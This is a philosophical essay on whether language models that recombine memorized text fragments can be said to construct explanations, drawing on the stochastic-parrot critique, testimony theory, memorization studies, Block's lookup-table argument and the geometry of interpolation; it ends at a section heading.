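# Does recombining memorized fragments count as constructing an explanation?

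## The question and its terms

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write explanations on request. Asked why the sea is salty, a model will usually give a fluent answer that includes causes. These models are trained on enormous quantities of human writing, which already contains many explanations, so an answer may reproduce, whole or in pieces, what other people worked out. The model may also have worked something out itself. Critics of language models often treat the reuse of old pieces as ruling this out. Whether it does depends partly on how the programs work and partly on what explaining is.

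### The parrot charge

The best-known version of the criticism comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of building ever larger language models. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" in its training data, guided by probabilities about which forms tend to go together but "without any reference to meaning". They call it a "stochastic parrot" because it repeats forms it has observed, with chance affecting which ones.

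That description makes two separate claims, one about recombination and one about meaning. The first concerns where the pieces of text come from and what governs how they are joined. The second rests on the argument that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only the forms, so a model that learns from that data has no access to the meanings. Bender, Gebru and colleagues add that the model's text has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. These objections don't depend on how much the model copies, and would apply equally to a program that never repeated even a two-word sequence from its training data. Conversely, an essayist who builds a paragraph entirely out of quotations may mean every word. Establishing whether a model reuses stored text or produces new text therefore does not settle whether its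 words have meaning.

The important word for explanation is "haphazardly", since fragments can also be stitched together with care. Bender put the point more strongly in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this is too strong. A program that stored a correct textbook and printed the right page on request would be reliably right without any reference to meaning. A more charitable reading is that nothing in the process is directed at correctness. This is a claim about what governs how fragments are joined, so it needs evidence about the process, and showing that fragments are reused is not enough.

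One of the four authors has since narrowed the meaning of the phrase. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, writes that the framing was meant to name the bad inference from fluent language to intelligence. The inference is bad, but its conclusion could still be true, so this version of the charge is compatible with almost any account of how a model arrives at its explanations.

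### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). During training, the model receives stretches of text from a vast collection of books, articles, websites and computer code, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers and on ratings or automatic checks of its own answers. To write, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training can improve the predictions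 for a passage by storing the passage or by acquiring a general rule that covers it and many others. Millière and Buckner think models can regurgitate long stretches of their training data and can also blend patterns from it into new outputs. We can infer very little about which of these happened in a given case from the fact that a model writes by predicting the next token.

### Recitation, recombination, construction

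Philosophers of science call the fact or event that needs explaining the *explanandum*, and the statements offered to explain it the *explanans*. If the explanandum is that the sea is salty, the explanans might be statements about rivers, dissolved minerals and evaporation. A *fragment* is a stored piece of an earlier explanation. It can be a phrase, a sentence, a single fact or a larger pattern.

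*Recitation* is reproducing a stored explanation of the explanandum at hand as a whole, word for word or in paraphrase. Someone who has memorized why a bicycle pump gets warm and applies that account to another object is therefore not reciting, even if she barely changes the wording. *Recombination* is joining stored fragments that the explainer had not stored together as an explanation of this explanandum. *Construction* is producing an explanation in such a way that the explainer deserves credit for working it out.

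Recitation and recombination are defined by where the pieces came from and whether they arrived together. Construction is an achievement, as solving a puzzle is, while writing down its solution need not be. What that achievement requires is in dispute, so the definition should not settle it. If constructing an explanation means producing one without stored pieces, then recombination never qualifies, and we learn nothing about language models or about explaining. Recombination would always qualify if any new sequence of sentences did, but then so would a textbook's sentences in shuffled order.

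### The text, the act and the understanding

"Explanation" can mean a text, as when somebody says that the explanation is on page 40. It can mean the act of explaining, which may take ten minutes. It can also mean what the explainer has understood, as when a mechanic has the explanation before he can put it into words. People can argue for a long time about whether language models "really explain" while using the word for different things.

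A thought experiment from the theory of testimony, which studies how people learn from what others say, helps to separate them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines Stella, a devout teacher of nine- and ten-year-olds who believes in creationism on faith. Stella admits that the evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares reliable notes from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* (Carter and Nickel quote the case in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*). The pupils seem to learn something that Stella doesn't know, since she doesn't believe it herself. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, agrees that hearers can learn from a speaker who disbelieves her own words, so long as the testimony is reliable.

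Stella, however, understands what she teaches but doesn't believe it. For a comparison with a language model, we need a teacher who doesn't understand the material. Suppose a substitute reads out a page of physics and couldn't answer a single question about it. A case from Carter and Nickel suggests that the page could still explain something to the class. Rupert has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian telephones the internet provider and repeats its instructions to him. Ian understands none of them, but Rupert repairs the connection. As Carter and Nickel point out, a critic can object that Ian is passing on hearsay, much as an answering machine would, rather than testifying. But this objection concerns Ian's status, and a critic who makes it still accepts that the words enabled Rupert to repair the connection.

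Still, repairing a router takes less than understanding why something happens. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, offers a closer case. Lilith, a science teacher, denies that humans cause global warming but teaches the mainstream theory well, from the proper sources. Malfatti argues that her students can come to understand climate change itself, which Lilith does not, because, unlike her, they believe the theory. But Lilith has to understand the *theory* well enough to show how its claims hang together, answer questions, and guess which false assumption is holding a student back. The substitute with her page can do none of this, so her pupils have to find the connections in the text by themselves. Some of them will, if they already know a little physics, because whether a text explains something to a hearer depends on the text and on what the hearer can do with it.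 This result is weaker than Lackey's or Malfatti's, but it is enough to show that the substitute may have explained the matter to half the class without having worked it out herself. A chatbot's user may likewise receive a good explanation whether or not the chatbot constructed it, so the dispute over recombination is about the producer.

The theory of testimony also shows why recombination is harder to judge than recitation. One reply to Lackey, which Carter and Nickel take from the philosopher Paul Faulkner, is that someone earlier in the chain did know about human evolution, and Stella only passed the knowledge on. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody earlier in the chain knows. Religious physicists discover a particle, referee the paper and confirm the result, all without believing it. A teacher who also doesn't believe it then teaches it to a class, and the students come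 to know it. Explanations have a similar structure. When the substitute recites, the credit for working out the explanation belongs to whoever wrote the page. But if someone joins fragments that nobody had joined before, there is no earlier author of the whole, even though each fragment may have one. Then either the person who joined them constructed the explanation, or a good explanation exists that nobody constructed.

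### The meteor and the four pupils

*WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of school science questions with explanations that human annotators wrote as lists of facts. One of the questions is why a meteor heats up as it passes through the atmosphere. The answer consists of five facts. The first three are that the air in front of a meteor compresses when the meteor enters the atmosphere, that a gas gets hotter when it compresses, and that air is a kind of gas. The other two only match up vocabulary, stating that "atmosphere" means air and that "passing through" is similar to "entering".

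These facts explain why the *air* gets hot, but the explanandum was the meteor, and the list includes no fact about heat passing from the air to the rock. Most readers supply this step without noticing, because they already know that hot things warm cooler things they touch. The annotation method may have helped to hide the gap. Annotators had to connect each fact to the question, the answer or another fact through shared words, and words for a rise in temperature occur in both the fact about gases and the correct answer. The list could therefore meet this requirement without the missing causal step.

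Suppose four pupils each hand in an identically worded repaired answer: "The meteor compresses the air ahead of it. Air is a gas, and a gas gets hotter when it compresses. The hot air then heats the meteor."

The *reciter* memorized this paragraph from a book, where it appeared under the heading "Why do meteors get hot?", and writes it down. Millière and Buckner compare a model that merely regurgitates its training data to a student who has found the answer key on the internet, and the reciter is like that student.

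The *matcher* never saw the paragraph. He has memorized thousands of separate sentences from different books, and he strings them together by the words they share. "Meteor" brings up a sentence that also contains "air", "air" brings up one with "gas", and he continues until "meteor" turns up again. This is roughly what the parrot charge describes. Xie and colleagues tried a similar, simple mechanical method, which ranks every fact in their collection by the words it shares with the question and the answer, giving rarer words more weight. For the meteor question, it ranked the fact about compressed air first. But the fact that a meteoroid is a kind of meteor came second, and the fact that "shooting star" means meteor came fifth. A fact about heat passing *into* the air, which is the wrong direction, came eighth. The fact that gases heat up when they compress, on which the whole explanation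 depends, came no higher than 137th. A matcher of this kind who gives a good answer has been very lucky. One with far richer statistics about which sentences follow which might succeed so regularly that "lucky" would be the wrong word, and it is not obvious what to call him then.

The *linker* has memorized the same separate sentences as the matcher. She starts from the hot meteor and searches her memory for something that would make it hot. She finds that hot air would, and that compression heats a gas. Compression helps only if air is a gas, so she adds a sentence saying that it is, and then another to account for the compression. She has *sensitivity to explanatory fit*, which the matcher lacks, meaning that she chooses and joins the parts because of how they bear on the explanandum, so her explanation changes when the relevant facts change. If she is asked about a rock falling towards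 the Moon, where there is hardly any air to compress, she will not give the same account. But every sentence she wrote is second-hand, and she may have no idea why compression heats a gas.

The *modeller* has none of these sentences in memory. She pictures a gas as many fast-moving molecules. The front of the meteor hits the molecules and knocks them forward faster than they came, as a racket does with a ball. A gas with faster molecules is hotter, and the molecules that strike the rock pass some of their energy on to it. She looks for words only after working this out, and they happen to be the same words that the others wrote.

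Malfatti's conditions for understanding a theory help distinguish these cases. They include awareness of which claims belong to the theory, a grasp of how the claims depend on one another, the ability to draw inferences and make predictions from them, and awareness of the mechanisms that would produce the phenomena. The reciter needs to know only the claims. The linker also sees how they depend on one another, and the modeller has a mechanism. But a person can understand a theory without constructing the explanation they give. For example, a physicist who could derive the whole answer from the behaviour of molecules may simply recite the paragraph.

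Hardly anyone would say that the reciter constructed an explanation. The modeller seems to have the safest claim, but she learned her picture of a gas from a teacher or a book. If that picture counts as a stored fragment, then she has recombined fragments too, using one that is bigger and more flexible than a sentence. Anyone who credits only her must explain how a model of gases differs in kind from a remembered fact about gases. Crediting the linker as well means accepting that recombining memorized fragments can be a way of constructing an explanation. It then has to be shown what separates the linker from the matcher, who drew on the same memory and wrote the same three sentences.

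## What counts as a fragment, as memorized and as new

### One sentence at five sizes

Whether the linker and the modeller recombine fragments depends on how long a fragment has to be. Bender, Gebru and colleagues give no length for the sequences they think a language model stitches together.

Whether a pupil recombined fragments depends on how long a fragment is. The middle sentence of the pupils' answer was "Air is a gas, and a gas gets hotter when it compresses." If a fragment is a whole passage, only the reciter used one, and he didn't combine it with anything. Very few texts other than anthologies recombine whole passages. If a fragment is a sentence, the matcher and the linker both recombined, because they had memorized this sentence and put it between two others. The modeller had memorized none of the sentences, so she did not. But she had surely met the phrase "gets hotter when" before,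 so she recombined too if a fragment is a phrase. If a fragment is a single word, everyone recombines. None of the pupils coined a word, and Newton wrote the *Principia* almost entirely in Latin words his readers already knew.

The fifth cut keeps only the form of the sentence: "X is a Y, and a Y does Z when W happens." Someone who has stored this pattern can use it to explain why a copper pipe gets longer when it warms: copper is a metal, and a metal expands when it warms. All four pupils, including the modeller, probably had the pattern. It spans more text than a phrase but fixes less of the wording, so a fragment's "size" can mean either how much text it spans or how much of that text it fixes.

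The claim that language models only recombine fragments applies to every writer if a fragment can be a single word, and to almost no writer if it has to be a whole passage. A critic who wants the claim to count against language models in particular has to name a size in between and explain why that size matters.

A token seems too small to be the fragment, even though a model writes one token at a time. Developers fix the list of tokens before training starts, and any text can be spelled out from that list, including texts that nobody would call copied. Copyright law suggests a larger unit. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. This definition suits copyright law because that law protects an author's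 expression. They also point out that a model might memorize other kinds of thing, such as an isolated fact or a writer's style.

For explanations, the best candidate for a fragment is probably the smallest piece that states what depends on what, such as "a gas gets hotter when it compresses." The words "gas" and "hotter" alone are too small. Someone who puts that claim together from words has made an explanatory connection, while someone who retrieves it whole has reused one. But the linker, who reused this connection, still had to see that it mattered to the meteor. So we can't determine who constructed the explanation even with the best-justified fragment size. That size does suggest a more useful question: which connections were already inside the pieces, and which did the explainer make by joining them?

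### How a learner could settle on a size

Linguists have a similar problem with sentences. Older theories assumed that speakers store words and parts of words and compute the rest, while many newer ones allow speakers to store idioms and other large pieces as well. *Fragment Grammars* (O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that learners work out how large the pieces should be. A learner who stores large pieces makes few choices when producing a sentence, but needs a huge stock of pieces that are each rarely useful. Small pieces are useful everywhere, but each sentence takes many choices. A fragment grammar is a probabilistic model of a learner who looks for the best balance, given the language the learner has heard.

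Suppose a noun phrase consists of a determiner ("a" or "the") and a noun ("chef", "soup" or "omelet"). To produce a noun phrase, the learner picks a stored piece or makes a new one, then fills any open slots. When making a new piece, the learner tosses a coin for each slot to decide whether to fill it permanently or leave it open in the stored piece. The result could be "a chef", "a" plus an open slot for a noun, or a pattern with two open slots.

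The more often the learner has used a piece, the more likely it is to come up again. In *Productivity and Reuse in Language*, O'Donnell, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) give the probability of reusing piece i as (n_i − a)/(N + b), where N is the number of draws so far, n_i is the number of those draws that produced piece i, and a and b are settings of the model. The probability of making a new piece is (aK + b)/(N + b), where K is the number of new pieces made so far. With a = 0 and b = 1, these probabilities become n_i/(N + 1) and 1/(N + 1). The same rule governs the choice of determiners and nouns.

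O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum compare a learner who hears "a chef" three times with one who hears "a chef", "a soup" and "a omelet" (their toy grammar has no "an"). They make the comparison by counting uses, but small numbers show it more exactly. Assume fair coins, a = 0 and b = 1, and let each word be equally likely whenever the learner makes a new choice of word. The probability of producing the three phrases is then:

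| What the learner stores | "a chef" three times | "a chef", "a soup", "a omelet" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole phrases | 1/72 | 1/373,248 |
| "a" plus an open slot | 1/216 | 1/3,888 |
| Two open slots | 1/648 | 1/11,664 |

The figure of 1/72 is the product of two coin tosses (1/2 × 1/2), a choice of "a" from two determiners (1/2), a choice of "chef" from three nouns (1/3), and two reuses of the finished phrase (1/2, then 2/3). A learner with two open slots must choose a determiner and a noun all three times, which makes the same data one-ninth as probable. When the nouns vary, storing whole phrases is by far the worst policy, and the best piece to store is the repeated "a" with an open slot for the noun.

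Some evidence suggests that people do something like this. O'Donnell, Goodman and Tenenbaum played two-syllable nonsense sequences to 308 people, varying how many different syllables appeared in each position, then asked which of two unfamiliar sequences belonged to the same language. Across nine conditions, participants' choices correlated at 0.97 with the model's predictions, although they also leaned towards sequences with a new first syllable, which the model did not predict. On English verbs, the 2011 study compared fragment grammars with models that store everything whole, compute everything from minimal parts, or keep pieces of every size. The fragment grammar performed best overall on regular past tenses, irregular past tenses and invented verbs. Luong, O'Donnell and Goodman found that fragment grammars also explained reading times better than models that favour only storage or only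 computation. A rival account is the Tolerance Principle, which Braginsky's *Evaluating models of productivity in language acquisition* describes as a trade-off in the time a speaker needs to search through stored forms.

All of this concerns words and grammar, so extending it to explanations is speculative. If the extension works, the best fragment size depends on the questions a pupil gets. A pupil whose teacher asks about meteors every week does well to memorize the whole paragraph. A pupil who also gets questions about bicycle pumps and diesel engines does better to memorize the fact about compressed gases and work out the rest each time. Reciting can therefore be a sensible response to a repetitive exam, and doesn't necessarily show that the pupil can't do anything else.

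The theory doesn't address whether the pieces fit the subject. A fragment grammar makes three phrases as probable as possible, and by that measure "a omelet" is as good as any other. A learner could have a stock of explanatory fragments that is ideal by this standard and still join them as the matcher does.

### What it takes to have memorized a text

Researchers who study memorization in language models usually avoid the question of size by fixing a length. In the most common test, extraction, they give the model the start of a training text and check whether the model continues it word for word. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a text as memorized if the first 32 tokens lead the model to produce the next 32 exactly. The pupils' whole answer is close to 32 tokens long.

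Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce significantly more training text when the model is larger, when the training data contains more copies of the text, and when the prompt is longer. The effect of prompt length makes it hard to say whether a model has memorized a passage, because the same model may fail to reproduce it after a short prompt and succeed after a long one. Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid this difficulty by treating memorization as a property that the model acquires in training, and a copied output as a sign of it. On that view, a model that has memorized an explanation can still sometimes produce it by some means other than recalling it.

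A test for word-for-word extraction also misses some memorized text and can count as memorized an answer the model could have worked out. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce a long *New York Times* passage that GPT-4 returned with only a few changes, such as "yellow cabs" for "signature yellow cabs". An exact test fails on any stretch of text that contains such a change. It also misses paraphrase, although paraphrasing a stored explanation is still recitation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can correctly add two numbers without having seen that sum before. If the sum is also in the training data, an extraction test will count it as memorized.

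Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, ask instead what would have happened if the model had never seen the text. They define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score by training 400 models on random quarters of each of three text collections. A recipe for Chinese pork soup with wonton noodles scored 0.58, meaning models trained on it got 58 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that weren't. A formulaic notice about stock options scored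 only 0.04, because the collection contained many notices like it.

This measure picks out rare texts, as Zhang and colleagues intended, which limits its use for explanations. Suppose a thousand websites carry the same paragraph about hot meteors. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, so the paragraph scores close to zero even if the model is reciting it. A low score therefore isn't evidence that the model worked anything out.

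Heavy dependence on a single training text isn't evidence of recitation either. Zhang and colleagues also measure influence, meaning how much the presence of one training text changes a model's performance on another. Suppose the modeller learned that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules from a single lesson that wasn't about meteors. Without that lesson she would have no answer about the meteor, so its influence on her answer is very large, perhaps as large as the book's influence on the reciter.

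### Ways of reproducing a text exactly

Prashanth and colleagues argue that even word-for-word reproduction takes several forms. They sorted passages that Pythia models, which are openly available and have public training data, reproduced into three groups. They use "recitation" for passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences. (Recitation as defined earlier doesn't require many copies.) "Reconstruction" covers predictable sequences, such as a repeated phrase or a numbered list, which a model can complete perfectly even if they never occurred in training. "Recollection" covers everything else, mostly passages that the model seems to have retained after few exposures. Recitation made up most of the total, but recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49 per cent of reproduced passages in the smallest model to 11.34 per cent in the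 largest.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether this division matches anything inside the models. They trained a separate neural network, of a kind common in image recognition, to identify a passage's group from the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given one. If the groups involve different processes, this network should be able to tell them apart. With the three groups plus passages that the model had not memorized, it scored 64.7 out of 100 on the group it handled worst, compared with 25 expected by chance.

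The problem was the recollection group, whose passages looked like members of the other groups. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorizing a text after a few exposures may be an illusion. Such passages may have near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or follow patterns that the definition of reconstruction missed. A simpler division into three groups worked much better: passages the model *guesses* because the opening largely determines the rest, passages it *recalls*, and passages it has not memorized. The worst score rose to 89.0, where chance is 33.3. Having fewer groups makes the task easier, but the improvement remains after correcting for this, with the worst score rising from about 53 to about 84 per cent of the way from chance to perfect.

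Attention weights are only part of what goes on in a model, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to today's leading systems. But it weakens the common assumption that a model that repeats 32 tokens of its training data had stored them. A significant share of the passages in this study were ones the model could largely have guessed. Such guessing is hardly construction, since continuing a numbered list takes no understanding, but it isn't retrieval of a stored passage either.

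### How much a model can store

Storage capacity also limits the size of the pieces. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can improve only by storing the data. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and training on more data did not raise that limit. As an example of a modern system, they mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same rate holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token.

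A language model can't store all of its training data as whole passages. It has to save space by storing what many passages share, and fragment grammars favor reusable pieces for much the same reason. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why, on real text, their models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity and only then began to generalize. But the limit is on the total amount stored. A few sentences about a meteor take up almost no room, so the model may still have stored any particular explanation whole, especially a popular one.

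Morris and colleagues also ran an extraction test on real text after removing all duplicates. With very small training sets, the models could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell, then levelled off at almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining matches at that point to generalization. Ordinary training data does contain duplicates, however, and Dentan and colleagues cite work by Carlini's group showing that language models memorize up to 1 per cent of their training data.

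That figure measures how much of the training data researchers can extract, not how much of a model's ordinary writing is new. How much counts as new depends on the length of the sequences checked. If a six-word sequence is old, both of the five-word sequences in it are old too, so the share of old sequences in a text can only fall or stay level as the length increases. At one word, the share is close to 100 per cent for almost everybody, and at the length of the whole text it is zero unless the text is a copy. The claim that most of a model's writing is new, or that most of it is copied, therefore has no definite meaning without a stated length.

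### Whether the text has to be new

Showing that a model's explanation is new at a chosen length doesn't show that the model constructed it. A random shuffle of the 27 words in the pupils' answer would almost certainly be new too, and it would explain nothing. Requiring the text to be a good explanation as well is not enough. If nobody had put the matcher's three sentences together before, his answer would be both new and a good explanation, but he would still have produced it by following shared words.

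Newness isn't necessary either. The modeller wrote the same paragraph that the reciter had memorized from a book. If construction required new wording, she wouldn't get credit for constructing the explanation, because of a book she had never opened. The ideas don't have to be new either. Darwin had written an unpublished essay on natural selection in 1844, but Alfred Russel Wallace still gets credit for working it out in 1858.

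In her work on creativity, the philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. Natural selection was new to Wallace, and the account of the meteor was new to the modeller. If construction requires newness at all, the explanation need only be new to the thinker, and even this may be too strict. If the modeller worked through the collisions again next week without relying on her memory of the first answer, she would be constructing the explanation a second time.

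Historical newness still has some value as evidence. If nobody has ever explained an event, a model that explains it correctly can't have recited the explanation. For this purpose the explanation itself has to be new, because a paraphrase of an old one can have entirely new wording.

It is harder to say what is new to a language model, because a model may have processed a text once in training and kept no usable trace of it. A person can forget a text too. Someone who read about meteors at ten, forgot all of it and works out the explanation at forty seems to deserve the credit, provided that the forgotten page really plays no part. By analogy, an explanation would be new to a model if the model would still have produced it even if its training data had contained no explanation of the same phenomenon. Testing this would require removing much more than the single text that Zhang and colleagues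 remove, and that would be hard to do for a popular topic. Passing the test would rule out recitation but wouldn't distinguish the matcher from the linker, since neither had seen the three sentences together.

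## Interpolation between stored patterns

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine with a memory so large that it would never have to do anything but recite. He used it to attack the view that being intelligent is just being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This view is drawn from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

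Block imagines a machine whose programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks one of the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types its fourth, and so on. The machine will reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. That processing needn't resemble ours. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians who behave just as we do unintelligent because their minds work by different methods. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour,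 not its inner processing, counts against it.

Block's machine is a look-up table, a system that stores a finished answer to every question and computes nothing else. It makes it hard to recognize construction from answers alone. If asked why a meteor heats up on its way to Earth, the machine will mention compressed air. If asked about a rock falling towards the Moon, it will give a different account, because its programmers wrote that one down too. The linker's explanations also change with the question, but she picks the sentences that bear on it herself, while the machine's programmers did that work in advance.

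### Why no real system is a look-up table

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes this precise with a much simpler task. A person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sums. He uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and after twenty steps he finds the sum printed on the page.

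There are 10^10 possibilities for each of the twenty numbers, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100 (a more usual estimate is 10^80), so each atom would have to hold 10^100 sums. A partial table is hardly any better, because the largest store anyone could build in 2009 held perhaps 10^20 numbers, and the chance of finding a random list among that many entries is one in 10^180.

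Book B, by contrast, is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Someone who memorizes it gets every list right, and Levesque claims that this person is really adding. Hardly anyone would deny that, even though the person produces every total by recombining a hundred memorized sums.

Whether someone who looks up stored sums is adding depends on how much of the task remains after the lookup, not on the size of the stored pieces. With Book C, the reader has a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, and he uses it to work down the list. Levesque counts this as addition too, in base 10^10 instead of base 10. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone with the same device would just be looking up the answer.

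Book A is finite, so a finite table would be enough for this task if the universe had room for it. If lists can be any length, no finite table is enough even in principle. Questions that call for an explanation are also too numerous to store. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, and if only one string in 10^40 is a sensible question, 10^40 questions remain. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, deny that language models are literally machines of Block's kind, because models can memorize only a limited amount and produce text that is absent from their training data. The argument works for arbitrary questions, but people don't ask questions at random. A modest table could hold answers to many of the questions schoolchildren ask, such as why the sky is blue and why the sea is salty.

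Levesque goes further and argues that once we rule out a table, the only way to get the sums right is to take the numbers apart and combine the results, which is what addition is. He thinks an unrestricted conversation in Chinese leaves even less room for trickery. He is probably right about addition, since each list of numbers has exactly one correct sum. But an explanation can be vague, partly right or merely plausible, which leaves room for methods that are neither tables nor understanding.

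Block mentions one such method, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitates a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It ranks key words, so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it picks out "father" and asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It stores very little and can respond to any sentence without understanding it. Levesque would answer, correctly, that such a program doesn't get the behaviour right for long, but we can't work out how good such shortcuts could become by counting possible questions.

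Levesque also concedes that someone who has learned Book B may never have heard of addition, and may not know that the marks on the paper are numbers. That hardly matters if we only want the sum. But someone who produced the paragraph about the meteor in this way, without knowing that any of the marks stood for air, would not know why meteors get hot.

### Interpolation as geometry

The more careful criticism of language models is that they *interpolate* between memorized examples, meaning roughly that they succeed only on new cases that fall between the memorized ones. This criticism has at least two meanings, and the evidence bears on them very differently.

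In geometry, the definition is exact. Describe each case by d numbers, so that it becomes a point in a space with d dimensions. A new case x is an interpolation of the training cases x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N = 1.

The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the training cases. Any point outside it is an extrapolation.

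Three meteors in a training set have these speeds and widths: 20 km/s and 1 cm, 40 km/s and 1 cm, and 20 km/s and 5 cm. Plotted by speed and width, they form a triangle. A meteor with a speed of 25 km/s and a width of 2 cm lies inside the triangle because it is a weighted average of the three, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A meteor with a speed of 40 km/s and a width of 5 cm lies outside, although both values occur in the training set. A new combination of familiar features can therefore count as extrapolation, so "interpolation" and "recombination" are not synonyms.

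In two dimensions, a few dozen well-scattered points will enclose most new ones. This stops being true as the number of dimensions grows. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, of the volume lies more than a twentieth of the radius below the surface. Nearly every new point is therefore close to the edge, where the training points are unlikely to surround it.

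Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem on how many samples interpolation requires. For points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 as d grows if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100, and about 10^459 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem describes a limit.

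Real images don't fill a ball evenly, and they may lie on a simple surface inside the large space. Balestriero and his co-authors found that this doesn't make interpolation easier if the surface curves. Even for points along a one-dimensional path that bends through many dimensions, the number of samples needed for interpolation grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the path. They also tested the internal representations of a trained image classifier, where similar images should sit close together. In ten of the 512 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. In thirty dimensions, the share was 14 per cent for handwritten digits and at most 1 per cent for two collections of photographs.

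On the geometric definition, then, it is false that these models only interpolate, but extrapolating in this sense doesn't require working anything out. A program that copies the answer from the nearest training case also extrapolates when a new case falls outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a case lies inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do. Knowing that a case is outside the hull also doesn't tell us how far outside it is. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 dimensions, and it describes the extent of that extrapolation as significant but limited.

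### Interpolation as similarity

Millière and Buckner define interpolation statistically. A model interpolates when the new case lies in a region that the training data support well, meaning that the case is similar enough to training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity". It extrapolates when the training data give little or no support. The sceptic they describe thinks that language models largely succeed at interpolation and are unreliable beyond it. This is a much better statement of the worry, but it depends on which notion of similarity is appropriate.

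Suppose a model's training data include an explanation of why meteors get hot but nothing else about heat. The model is then asked why the fuel in a diesel engine ignites without a spark, and why a rock doesn't heat up as it falls towards the Moon. If we measure similarity by shared words and topics, the Moon question is closer to the training data, since it also concerns a rock falling from space. But the diesel question is closer if we measure similarity by mechanism. A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, and a meteor gets hot through the same physics, whereas the rock near the Moon has hardly any air to compress.

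A model that answers the diesel question correctly has therefore extrapolated by one measure and interpolated by the other. A critic can always choose the measure based on mechanism and say that the model "only interpolated", but this concedes that the model treats cases as alike when the same causes are at work in them, which is most of what we ask of the linker. The charge is a serious objection only with a shallow measure, such as shared words. A critic who uses that measure makes the risky prediction that the model will get the Moon question wrong and talk about hot air.

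We also have to choose the measure before running the test. If we call a case "inside the training distribution" whenever the model succeeds and "outside" whenever it fails, no result could count against the claim.

### Pictures made from patches

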